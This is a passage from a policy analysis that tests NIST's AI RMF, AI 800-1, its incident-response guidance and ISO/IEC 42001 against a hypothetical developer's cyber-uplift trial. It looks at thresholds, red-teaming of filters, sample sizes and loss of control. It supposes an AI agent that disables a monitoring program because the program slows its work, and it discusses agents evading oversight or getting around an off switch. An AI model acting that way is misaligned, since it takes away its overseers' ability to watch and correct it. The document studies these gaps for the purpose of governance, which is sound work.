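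The Berkeley profile adds detail to two of the subcategories that the developer in the running case exploited. Under Map 1.5, where the Core calls only for a documented tolerance, the profile advises developers to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. Under Manage 1.1, it advises them to revisit its high-priority steps, including those thresholds, when deciding whether to proceed to a major stage of development or deployment. A developer that followed this advice would have set a limit well before day 30 and would have found it much harder to invent one after seeing the result.

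The profile shows that thresholds and go/no-go decisions can be added to the AI RMF without changing its structure. Its suggestions on triggers and responses are better than NIST's, but they don't solve the drafter's problem, because the profile is voluntary guidance and the developer still chooses the level. A contractor that would accept a NIST document as a contract standard might also object to a university publication.

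AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, fit the Core less well than chatbots do. Dhiman mentions community proposals for an agentic profile and sees a widening gap between the established frameworks and agents. Under Map 3.3, for example, the organisation specifies the system's "targeted application scope", which is hard for an agent that can use a web browser and a command line to do almost anything.

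Manage 2.4 is the subcategory of the Core that comes closest to addressing loss of control. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. That would cover an off switch, but the subcategory doesn't mention testing whether an agent could get around the switch. An agent profile that dealt with severe risk would need such a test, and a threshold for how much an agent can do unsupervised before its developer has to pass the test. Until NIST adopts such a profile, an agency that wants these requirements would have to write them into the contract or cite an outside proposal by title and version.

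### What the 2025 revision order would remove

A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists the three subjects that the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove: misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Only the last appears by name in the Core. The instruction applies most clearly to Govern 3, on "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". NIST would probably also change Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. The closest match to the other two subjects is Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and running models.

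The deletions needn't affect the provisions on severe risk. Manage 1.1, Measure 2.6 and the sentence about ceasing development don't mention any of the three subjects, so NIST could carry out the order and leave them unchanged. Changing Govern 3.1 could have a small side effect, because NIST asks there for teams with varied disciplines and expertise in the same sentence as demographic diversity. If NIST cut the whole subcategory, the framework would lose one reason to bring a biologist or a security specialist into a decision, although Measure 1.3 separately provides for consulting domain experts.

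The order names the AI RMF but not the Generative AI Profile, which gives the three subjects more space. The profile's 12 risks include information integrity, which covers misinformation, and environmental impacts. If NIST edits the profile to match, a careless deletion in action GV-1.3-006 could remove both large-scale risks and threats to public information, because the action refers to them in a single sentence.

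NIST gives major revisions a new first number, such as 2.0, and minor ones a new second number, such as 1.1 or 1.2, so the version number will give a first indication of how much has changed. A table describes each change. In either case, a drafter should check that the sentence about ceasing development is still there before relying on it.

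## Testing NIST AI 800-1 on the misuse of foundation models

AI 800-1 is closer than the AI RMF to what a frontier safety clause needs, because it concentrates on the misuse of highly capable models. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft, gives as examples of misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who did not consent. It also has an appendix on the problem facing the developer in the running case, whose model raised people's success rate in a simulated cyberattack from 20 to 45 per cent.

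### Seven objectives and 36 kinds of record

NIST sets seven objectives that developers "should aim to meet" and suggests 20 practices for meeting them. Each practice comes with recommendations, which give details that often determine whether it works, and a list of documentation that could show whether and how well the developer carried it out.

| Objective | Practices | Kinds of record | A record the agency in the running case could ask for |
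|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify misuse risk | 3 | 7 | The list of ways attackers might use the model |
| 2. Plan to manage it | 2 | 5 | The steps planned in case the safeguards prove inadequate |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | 2 | 2 | A summary of the security measures |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | 2 | 5 | A description of the trial, detailed enough to repeat it |
| 5. Mitigate it before deployment | 3 | 5 | The reasons for deciding that the risk was acceptable |
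| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | 5 | 9 | A summary of how the company responds to incidents |
| 7. Disclose practices | 3 | 3 | A public transparency report |
| Total | 20 | 36 | |

The records it suggests are the best reason to cite the draft. A contracting officer who knows nothing about hacking can see whether a company has produced a list of threats and pass it to somebody who does. But NIST describes the practices as examples, which organisations follow "in a manner they deem appropriate". A developer may replace one practice with another, in which case NIST suggests keeping similar records and explaining why the alternative works at least as well.

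### Planning before training

Under Practice 1.1, the developer forecasts its model's abilities before there is a model to test. It looks at proxy models, which are models already in use that probably have similar abilities, and collects evidence on how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards hold up. In the running case, the proxy might be the developer's previous model. If criminals had used that model to write malware, the developer would have had reason to expect misuse of the new one long before its trial. The method is weakest for the most capable models because no model in public use matches them. NIST recommends that developers judge how uncertain their forecasts are, and consider testing more often and planning more safeguards if the model might be dangerous.

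The developer then writes threat profiles (Practice 1.2). A threat profile states who might misuse the model, what they would try to do, how the model would help, and what harm would follow. For example, a moderately skilled criminal gang might use the model to get into a hospital's network and install ransomware, forcing it to cancel operations. A foreign intelligence service using the same ability would need its own profile. The profiles also show which actors a trial's results apply to, since moderately skilled participants are a fair stand-in for the gang but not for the intelligence service. NIST wants the profiles to exist before training starts, so a developer whose first profile dates from the month of the sale has not followed the practice.

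Practice 1.3 is to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. NIST limits the estimate to marginal risk, measured against what attackers can do with existing models and other tools. In the cyber appendix, NIST suggests starting from the harm that a type of attack already causes and estimating how far the model would increase it. A model could automate work so that each attacker attempts more attacks, raise the share of attacks that succeed, or let more people attack. In NIST's example, a model that takes over a task filling 20 per cent of an attacker's time allows 25 per cent more attacks, and so 25 per cent more harm.

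In the running case, the estimated damage depends heavily on the baseline. If the relevant attacks cost hospitals $200 million a year, raising the success rate from 20 to 45 per cent multiplies the successful attacks by 2.25 and adds $250 million. If the baseline is instead the competitor's model from the earlier example, which has a 42 per cent success rate, the multiplier is only about 1.07 and the new model adds about $14 million. The developer will prefer the smaller figure and can cite NIST's advice to count existing models.

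Neither figure is very reliable. NIST warns that the relationship is unlikely to be linear, since extra targets may be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. A reviewer could at least see which baseline the developer had used, but NIST suggests no limit on the combined risk from successive models.

Objective 2 is to match each expected ability with the safeguards it would need, and to plan how the company will decide on deployment. NIST suggests listing "concrete steps to take" if later tests show that the safeguards are inadequate. A developer that had written such a list would already have a response to its 45 per cent. But what counts as inadequate depends on the company's own risk tolerance, and NIST expects plans to change with the factors that affect tolerance, "such as increases in expected benefits". NIST probably had benefits to society in mind but doesn't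 specify whose benefits count, so a developer could argue that a large federal contract justifies accepting more risk.

The strictest advice in the draft is under Objective 3, on security. Some models are safe only as long as nobody steals them. NIST recommends that a company develop such a model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and "adjust or halt further development" if it learns that the risk has grown. This advice applies during training, well before any sale. To guard against malicious employees, NIST suggests limiting access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or requiring two people to approve access. But the developer judges what counts as sufficient, and the objective's title ends with "if necessary".

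### Testing the model and its safeguards

Objective 4 has one practice for testing what the model can do and another for testing whether its safeguards work. For the first, NIST recommends testing during training, after training and once the model is part of a product. Developers can start with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive ones if the cheap tests can't rule out a dangerous ability. Testers should try to get the best performance out of the model, with better prompts, software tools or further training. If real attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the result.

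NIST AI 800-1 recommends testing safeguards by red-teaming, in which a friendly team tries to get past them. It also recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attacker in the threat profile. If the team has less of any of these, the developer can compensate, for instance by giving it extra access to the model or splitting the task into parts.

Suppose the developer in the running case gives three contractors two days to get past its filter on hacking requests, and they fail, but the gang in its threat profile could spend two months. The records NIST suggests keeping include the team's expertise, access and time, so a reviewer could see that the failure is weak evidence that the filter works. A developer that followed the recommendation might have told the contractors how the filter works, or let them attack it one layer at a time. NIST also recommends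 considering independence from the developer when choosing team members, and trying to remove legal obstacles, such as terms of service that ban the attacks the team needs to attempt.

### From residual risk to a decision

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under Practice 5.2, the developer estimates this risk for each planned deployment, considering who would get access and how much. If the developer can't manage the risk adequately, it decides under Practice 5.3 whether to modify or delay the deployment.

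Assessing each deployment separately suits the developer in the running case. A federal agency with vetted staff is a low-risk customer, so the developer can truthfully record a low residual risk for this sale, even if it will offer the same model to the public a week later. An agency worried about catastrophic risk would need to see the assessments for every deployment of the model. NIST includes them among the suggested records, but the agency would not receive them under a contract that covered only records for the product being bought.

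NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety in case the real risk after deployment is higher than the measured risk. Attackers keep learning how to use a model and get around its safeguards, and testers can't foresee everything they will find. In the previous section, the developer set its limit at a 50 per cent success rate, so a result of 45 per cent passed. With a margin of ten percentage points, it would have to treat the result as 55 per cent, and the model would fail. NIST recommends considering a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, and this one could be both. But NIST doesn't suggest a size, and its glossary defines the margin as one that a developer "may choose to leave", so this developer would presumably leave none.

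A table of example safeguards in AI 800-1 has a row headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but the text beside the heading is milder. NIST writes that if other practical safeguards are not enough, it "may be appropriate" to change the development plan significantly, including by delaying development if necessary. An agency that cited only AI 800-1 would leave out the AI RMF's firmer sentence about ceasing development.

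The last two objectives apply mainly after release. Under Objective 6, the developer watches for misuse, sets up a process for responding to it, protects people who report problems, promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith, and pays rewards for finding flaws. Under Objective 7, it publishes regular reports on its risks and safeguards, shares its methods with other companies and reports incidents of misuse. Many of the resulting records, such as a policy on outside researchers, are easy to check for, but they would do little to help the agency decide whether to accept delivery on day 30.

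NIST accepts that developers will keep sensitive details from the public, and the only other recipients it mentions are national security authorities. A purchasing agency would not automatically receive these details, so the contract would have to require the developer to share them.

### The appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse

The appendix on chemical and biological misuse has the fullest advice on uplift studies, such as the trial in the running case. NIST suggests recruiting participants with the same skills as the attacker in the threat profile, and testing those skills rather than relying on self-reports. Participants need time to get used to the model, and the two groups must not share information. The time limit should match the time an attacker would have, or the task should be reduced to fit the time available. NIST also advises looking closely at the best performers,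 because a few very successful novices could be a serious danger even if average performance barely improves.

The advice on sample size would matter most in the running case. With 20 people in each group, success rates of 45 and 20 per cent mean nine successes against four. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 3 to plus 53 percentage points, so the developer could report that it had found no statistically significant effect. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 16 to 34 points. NIST recommends samples large enough to "rule out concerning effect sizes", which a trial with 20 people per group could not do. This rightly makes the developer responsible for running a large enough trial, since a small enough one can always fail to find an effect.

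However, this advice isn't in the cyber appendix, which deals mostly with automated tests in which the model attacks a practice system by itself. The appendix has useful advice on those tests, such as to give the model the tools a human expert would use and to check that the answers weren't in its training data. But NIST describes methods for separating a human operator's contribution from the model's as still "nascent". A developer could therefore claim that the guidance on sample sizes doesn't apply to its cyberattack trial, unless the contract extends that guidance to every uplift study.

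The chemical and biological appendix also contains the draft's closest equivalent to a capability threshold with a response attached. NIST sorts seven kinds of task into three groups according to how much legitimate use they have. Literature review, for example, has plenty, while help with spreading a harmful agent has almost none. Each group has its own suggested access controls, from a basic identity check to heavy restrictions and continuous monitoring. But the groups depend only on the type of task, not on how well the model performs it. A model that gives hopeless laboratory advice would be in the same group as one that gives excellent advice, so a developer can't use the table to determine when a new model has become dangerous. The cyber appendix has no such table.

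NIST acknowledges that filters have limits against cyber misuse. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may send the model the same request, so a developer may be unable to block all misuse without also blocking legitimate work. One alternative is to give vetted defenders access first, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the model. NIST notes that many organisations are slow to install repairs and that some old systems can no longer receive them. The invented developer could present the federal sale as an early release to a trusted customer, which would be reasonable if it held back the public release for long enough.

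Both appendices depend on knowledge that developers often lack. NIST points out that government bodies know more than companies do about who might attempt a chemical or biological attack, and can supply threat profiles for testing. In a federal contract, the customer could name the office that will supply these profiles instead of accepting the developer's own.

### AI 800-1 on the seven questions

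For misuse risk, AI 800-1 scores "suggests" on all seven questions, the same as the AI RMF.

| Question | What NIST suggests | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Threat profiles, with weapons and cyberattacks as examples | Which threats go on the list |
| Trigger | Criteria that match safeguards to abilities | The level, and the risk tolerance behind it |
| Measurement | Tests that get the most out of the model; detailed advice on biological and chemical uplift studies | Which tests to run, and against which baseline |
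| Response | Changing or delaying the deployment, or the development if necessary | Whether it has managed the risk adequately |
| Safeguards | Evidence that they work before relying on them; red teams comparable to real attackers | How much evidence is enough, and how large a margin to leave |
| Timing | Threat profiles before training; tests during and after it | How often to repeat the tests |
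| Checking | 36 kinds of record, including a public report | Which details outsiders see |

Under AI 800-1, the two developers in the previous section could again reach opposite decisions from the same result. But the one determined to sell would find it harder to hide how it made its decision. If it kept the suggested records, a reviewer could find out when it wrote its threat profiles, how long its red team had for testing and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Someone who understands the tests could use those records to challenge the decision.

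A contract drafter could make the records mandatory in one sentence because NIST has already described them specifically. The trigger is harder to make mandatory because the draft sets no level for it. That omission is understandable, since NIST describes the methods for measuring misuse risk as still changing, but the agency would have to set the level itself or require the developer to set one and defend it.

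### Accidents, loss of control and internal use

The scores above apply only to deliberate misuse. In a footnote on scope, NIST writes that the draft "does not cover risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". Yet the definition of a dual-use foundation model includes a model that could pose a serious risk by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A reader who saw only the definition might reasonably think the draft covers loss of control.

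The mismatch probably arose because NIST took the definition from Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's revoked order on AI, and then narrowed the risks to those in which a person misuses the model. The definition determines which models the guidelines cover. A model that is good at deceiving its overseers is therefore a dual-use model, but the practices address that ability only where somebody exploits it to do harm.

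A threat profile in AI 800-1 has to name a threat actor and a malicious task, which excludes harm that nobody intended. Suppose a developer sets an AI agent to work on its own software, and the agent disables a monitoring program because the program slows the task down. If nobody told it to do this or wanted harm, there is no threat actor or malicious task to name. The developer could follow all 20 practices without ever testing whether its agents do this kind of thing. The chemical and biological appendix does mention unintentional harm, but NIST is referring there to researchers without enough safety training. On loss of control, AI 800-1 scores "silent" on all seven questions.

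NIST AI 800-1 does not fully cover models used only inside the company. It recommends tests during training and protection against theft, both of which apply before release. For the most dangerous models, it suggests logging what employees do with them, allowing only some staff to access them, and requiring several people to be present. These are sensible protections against a malicious employee, and the logs might also reveal a model acting on its own.

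The decisions under Objective 5 of the AI 800-1 draft are about "deployments", but the glossary doesn't define the word. Its examples of distribution channels all involve giving outsiders access. A developer could use a new model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, and claim that it hadn't deployed anything and so had no residual risk to assess. A contract that relied on AI 800-1 would need its own definition of deployment that includes internal use. It would also need separate text on loss of control, because a safety framework could follow the draft in full without mentioning it.

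### What changed after the comments on the first draft

NIST lists five main changes it made after receiving comments on the first draft. It added appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, added another on methods of measurement, emphasized marginal risk more, adapted the guidelines to open models, and described what companies other than the developer can do. None of these changes widened the scope to accidents.

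The measurement appendix is the most useful of these for somebody reviewing a framework. In it, NIST sorts tests by how closely they resemble the real misuse, from an authorised attempt to break into a working computer system down to tasks much easier than the misuse. A model's failure on an easy task is some evidence that it can't do the hard one, but success shows little about the danger. A developer that reports only easy tests can therefore make a credible claim of safety while its models fail them, but has to move to harder tests once they pass.

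The change on open models matters because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy and modify them, and the developer can't take them back. NIST suggests that developers consider first releasing a model through their own servers, to learn how people use it while they can still withdraw it. The emphasis on marginal risk probably helps developers of open models, who can argue that similar weights are already available.

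### What NIST has published since

NIST's AI centre lists no later version of AI 800-1 among its releases. It has published a series of narrower documents, most of them on measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, with comments open until 31 March 2026. The draft covers tests that a computer can run and score automatically. AI 800-3 is about the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4 surveys practices and challenges after deployment. These documents develop parts of Objectives 4 and 6, but they do not cover the decision to delay or cancel a deployment, which was the weakest part of AI 800-1.

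In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is the first of these documents to deal directly with models that act against their operators' wishes, and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Its ten voluntary practices cover five stages of an incident: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The reporting stage includes notifying the government.

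The document introduces the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed, and it doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition is therefore almost the reverse of AI 800-1's scope, which requires a malicious person. The case of the agent that disabled a monitoring program, which AI 800-1 leaves out, would be a control incident if the agent's action was significant. The practices also cover near misses.

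The October document also fills much of the gap on internal use. Control incidents can happen during development, evaluation or use, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company, so a developer can't claim to be exempt because it hasn't deployed the model. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, a trade press report (gHale, 2026), adds that the practices especially concern models not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards.

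But incident management applies only once an agent is running. Under a frontier safety framework, a company should also decide whether to run the agent, by testing how well the model can evade oversight and setting a level at which the company must add safeguards or stop. None of the ten practices requires such a decision. The closest is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident, which gives a contract at least one condition for resuming work. NIST, NSA and CISA also let organisations set their own criteria for incident severity, and list severity scores as future work. A contractor could therefore rate an incident as minor and argue that some of the practices didn't apply.

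NIST may issue more guidance on incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants, which covered harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The planned work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources for model developers.

NIST returned to misuse in SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft it published for comment on 24 November 2026. Better guidance would help, because uplift studies are hard to do well. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on these studies and identifies problems at every stage, from design onwards. The solutions it describes include standard libraries of tasks and test systems with version numbers. If two developers gave participants the same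 task from such a library, under the same conditions, an agency could compare a gain of 25 points at one company with a gain of 10 at the other. At present, the difference might only mean that one company chose an easier task.

A common method would also make it harder for the developer in the running case to choose a small sample or a convenient time limit. It would not determine whether 25 points is too many, so a contract that cited SP 2400-801 would still need another source for the maximum and the consequence of exceeding it.

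The government may at least be getting people who can interpret the results. NIST's centre has signed an agreement with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of AI during procurement for USAi, the government's shared AI service. The centre's evaluators could check whether a developer's trial was large enough and its red team strong enough. To reject a model based on their findings, they would need a contract term that defines which results count as a failure.

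## Testing ISO/IEC 42001

Unlike the two NIST documents, ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that a developer can breach. A company that has never audited its own management system doesn't conform, whatever its reasons. But most of the requirements call for a process, and the company decides what that process has to achieve.

ISO sells the 51-page standard for 225 Swiss francs. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage AI risks and opportunities across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

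### Seven clauses and 38 controls

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in Clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO's standards on quality and information security. The organisation works out its context and the scope of its management system (Clause 4). Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign roles (5). It plans how to deal with risks (6), provides people, skills and records (7), carries out the plans (8), audits and reviews the results (9), and corrects what went wrong (10).

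Annex A lists 38 controls, which fall under nine objectives by Dhiman's count. A control is any measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", from a policy to a software filter.

| Subject of the objective | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | A written AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | A way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | A record of the computing resources used |
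| Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing effects on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Verification and validation |
| Data | 5 | Requirements for data quality |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | A plan for communicating incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keeping to the intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Dividing responsibilities between companies |
| Total | 38 | |

The controls use "shall", but an organisation needn't adopt them all. It chooses the ones it needs, adds its own where Annex A falls short, and gives its reasons in the Statement of Applicability. A definition in ISO/IEC (2023) also requires this statement to reflect every identified risk and the controls for it. If cyberattacks are missing from a frontier developer's statement, the developer either never identified them as a risk or didn't follow this requirement.

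A frontier developer would struggle to justify excluding a control on testing, but it could more easily include every control and do the minimum. Annex B gives more detailed advice on each control, but the advice is worded as "should", and an organisation doesn't have to explain in its statement of applicability why it ignored any of it.

The organisation also sets the scope of its management system and must document it. Speeki, a compliance company, advises that a narrow scope may be appropriate at first. The developer in the running case could include the team that sells to government and leave out the researchers who train the models, so the requirements wouldn't apply to training.

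Clause 4.1 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, so a contract that cited ISO/IEC 42001 would bring in one of the subjects that the White House told NIST to remove from the AI RMF. The clause has no similar requirement for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

### From risk criteria to an accepted risk

Clause 6.1 requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so the developer chooses it unless, as Dhiman notes, the context, a contract or the law sets one.

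Other ISO documents show that there was an alternative. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2022 paper, cites two ISO definitions. In Guide 51, on safety standards, acceptable risk depends on "the current values of society", while Guide 73, on vocabulary, defines risk appetite as the risk that an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain". The criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 are closer to a risk appetite than to Guide 51's acceptable risk.

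The standard also defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. This covers both the chance that the developer will lose a federal sale and the chance that its model will help a gang shut down a hospital. The developer could list both risks and give the lost sale a higher priority.

In the risk assessment that follows, the organisation identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, which it also sets itself. It estimates each risk's likelihood and its consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, then compares the result with its criteria. Its method must give consistent results when repeated, but the standard provides no rating scale. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 has neither a taxonomy of AI failures nor a risk measure that an organisation could score.

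Suppose the developer in the running case rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and accepts any score below 12. It gives cyber misuse a severity of 4. For the federal sale, it puts the likelihood at 2 because the agency vets its staff, so the score is 8 and the risk is acceptable. For a public release, it puts the likelihood at 4, so the score is 16 and the developer has to treat the risk.

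ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify whether the 45 per cent success rate in the developer's trial should be rated as a likelihood of 4 or 2. An auditor could object if the developer had rated a similar model differently the year before, but would have much less basis for objecting that both ratings were too low.

To treat a risk, the organisation chooses an option, determines which controls it needs, compares them with Annex A and writes a plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The developer could add a filter on hacking requests and lower the likelihood to 2, which would bring the public release's score down to 8 as well. According to a note to the definition of "control", controls may not always have the intended effect, so a filter that attackers can get past is still a control.

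Risk treatment doesn't have to make anyone safer. Ziosi and colleagues avoid the term "treatment" in their 2026 catalogue because in ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, it includes transferring or accepting a risk, neither of which reduces the harm. The developer might try to transfer the risk by buying insurance, but this may be difficult because insurers are beginning to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Even a good policy would only pay for the damage to the hospital afterwards.

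The impact assessment is the part of the standard that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. The organisation must assess how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. This requirement is firmer than anything in the AI RMF or AI 800-1, under which a developer may skip the assessment. The developer in the running case ran a trial on criminal hacking, so it could hardly call that misuse unforeseeable. But the standard requires it only to consider the result, so it could write that the model may help criminals attack hospitals, rate the risk as acceptable and still deliver on day 30.

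### The controls nearest to frontier safety

Four of the Annex A controls cover ground that a frontier safety framework would also cover.

- **Verification and validation.** The organisation must define and document how it tests a system, with criteria for using those tests. A cyberattack trial with 200 people in each group would satisfy this control, and so might a check that the model's code runs.
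- **Deployment.** The organisation must have a deployment plan and make sure that a system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. If the developer's plan said that outsiders must first try to defeat its filter, shipping without that test would be a breach. The plan could also require nothing more than a manager's approval.
- **Operation and monitoring.** The organisation must define what the system needs once it is running, such as performance monitoring, repairs and updates. This suits a system that breaks down or becomes less accurate. A model that gives a criminal excellent help is performing well by most of these measures.
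- **Communication of incidents.** The organisation must have a plan for telling the system's users about incidents. The federal agency is a user and should hear about them, but a hospital attacked by another customer isn't. Annex B advises the organisation to consider which authorities to notify, without making that mandatory.

These controls would give an agency documents to request and make it harder for a developer to release a model without anyone deciding to. None of them specifies a result that would require the developer to delay a release.

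### ISO/IEC 42001 on the seven questions

The standard scores "requires" on timing and checking. It scores "suggests" on the other five questions because its "shall" sentences there are so general that a developer could satisfy them without addressing any severe harm.

| Question | Score | What the developer must do | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Suggests | Assess effects on people and society, including from foreseeable misuse | Whether weapons or cyberattacks are on the list |
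| Trigger | Suggests | Set criteria for acceptable risk | Every criterion |
| Measurement | Suggests | Define and document its tests | Which tests, with which participants and tools |
| Response | Suggests | Treat unacceptable risks; have managers accept what remains | Whether to delay or cancel the sale |
| Safeguards | Suggests | Determine the controls it needs and compare them with Annex A | How strong they are, and how much evidence is enough |
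| Timing | Requires | Repeat assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes | How long the intervals are, and whether testing starts before training |
| Checking | Requires | Keep records, audit itself and write a Statement of Applicability | What the agency gets to see |

The developer determined to sell could still do so, but ISO/IEC 42001 would give it less freedom than the AI RMF to choose its limit after seeing the result. It must have criteria in place when it assesses the risk, control versions of its documents, and plan changes to the management system. An auditor would have good reason to object if the developer had moved the limit to 50 per cent the day after the trial, but would find the documents in order if it had written a limit of 90 per cent a year earlier.

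ISO/IEC 42001 is broader than AI 800-1 in two useful ways. It covers AI systems that an organisation develops or uses as well as those it provides, so it still applies to a model kept in-house if the scope of the management system includes that work. It also covers unintended harm. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001* (2023) shows seven sources of risk in Annex C, including a system's level of automation. Loss of control fits naturally under that heading, but Annex C is informative, not mandatory, so an organisation can conform without testing whether its models evade oversight.

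### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Organisations can draw that guidance from other frameworks and standards and from their own experience. ISO/IEC 23894, which ISO and IEC published ten months earlier, is the obvious companion because it covers only AI risk management.

ISO/IEC 23894 guides an organisation through the steps of ISO 31000, from defining the context and criteria to recording the results, and adds AI-specific guidance. Its annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, and match risk management tasks to the stages of an AI system's life cycle. A developer that followed it would have considered risks at the design stage instead of waiting until the last month before a sale, and would have better records of how it reached its ratings.

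But ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance. According to the catalogue entry for the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894* (2024), any organisation can customise it to its own context. The standard also uses the same broad definition of risk, which *AI Cards* (2024), a proposal for documenting AI risks, criticises for having no connection to potential harm to individuals. Citing both standards in a contract would give the agency fuller records, but the developer would still choose the limit.

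### Why the European Union commissioned a different standard

The European Union had to decide whether ISO/IEC 42001 was enough to meet a legal requirement in its AI Act. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to have a quality management system. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which is one the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, gets a presumption of conformity, so the authorities have to prove that it broke the law.

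In January 2024, *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), from the law firm DLA Piper, expected the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and the standard to become a harmonised one. Instead, their joint AI committee started work on its own quality management standard. That September, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee, citing "the specificities of the European context", had also declined to develop two other standards jointly with ISO and IEC, on risk management and trustworthiness.

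The main reason was whose risks the standard addresses. In a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote that existing international standards tend to focus on "protecting the objectives of organisations using AI", whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The brief describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, though it finds some of the standard's clauses worth reusing. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same reason for requesting a new standard.

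In the running case, the largest threat to the developer's own objectives may be missing the 30-day deadline, while the largest threat to the public is that somebody uses the model to attack a hospital. The JRC's criticism is slightly too strong when applied to ISO/IEC 42001 alone, because the standard's impact assessment does cover harm to people. But the developer still judges that harm by its own criteria.

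The new standard, EN 18286, is stricter about this. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers, so a provider can't decide for itself what quality means. One clause covers risks to the functioning of the management system, and another covers risks in making the product, with explicit requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights. Separate clauses cover verification and validation, monitoring after sale, and reporting serious incidents. An annex maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 management system needn't start again.

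CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version of EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the EU AI Act. Providers have time to adopt it because the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in 2026. According to Dhiman, these duties now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

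The names are easy to confuse because European bodies also adopted the international text, which the catalogue of Slovenia's standards institute, SIST (2026), lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. "EN" marks a European standard but doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity.

For a US agency, the EU's decision is useful but limited evidence. The Commission was checking whether ISO/IEC 42001 fitted a particular European law, which an American contract doesn't have to fit. The JRC's main point still applies, since an agency worried about catastrophic risk also wants to protect people outside the company. However, EN 18286 wouldn't solve the agency's problem, because the Commission's request for standards excluded the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models. The Commission endorsed a voluntary code of practice for those duties instead.

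### The case for process rules

Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 can argue that it lasts because it is general. Anthropic's fixed safeguard levels lasted less than three years, but a duty to reassess risks after a significant change doesn't go out of date when a model passes a test. Even the JRC accepts that a standard needn't prescribe specific measures for every AI system.

The standard also makes particular people responsible. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains that Clause 5.3 requires senior management to assign responsibility for running the management system and for reporting on its performance. In the running case, a manager would have to accept the remaining risk before the developer could release the model. A manager who expects investigators to read that approval after an attack might ask for a larger trial first.

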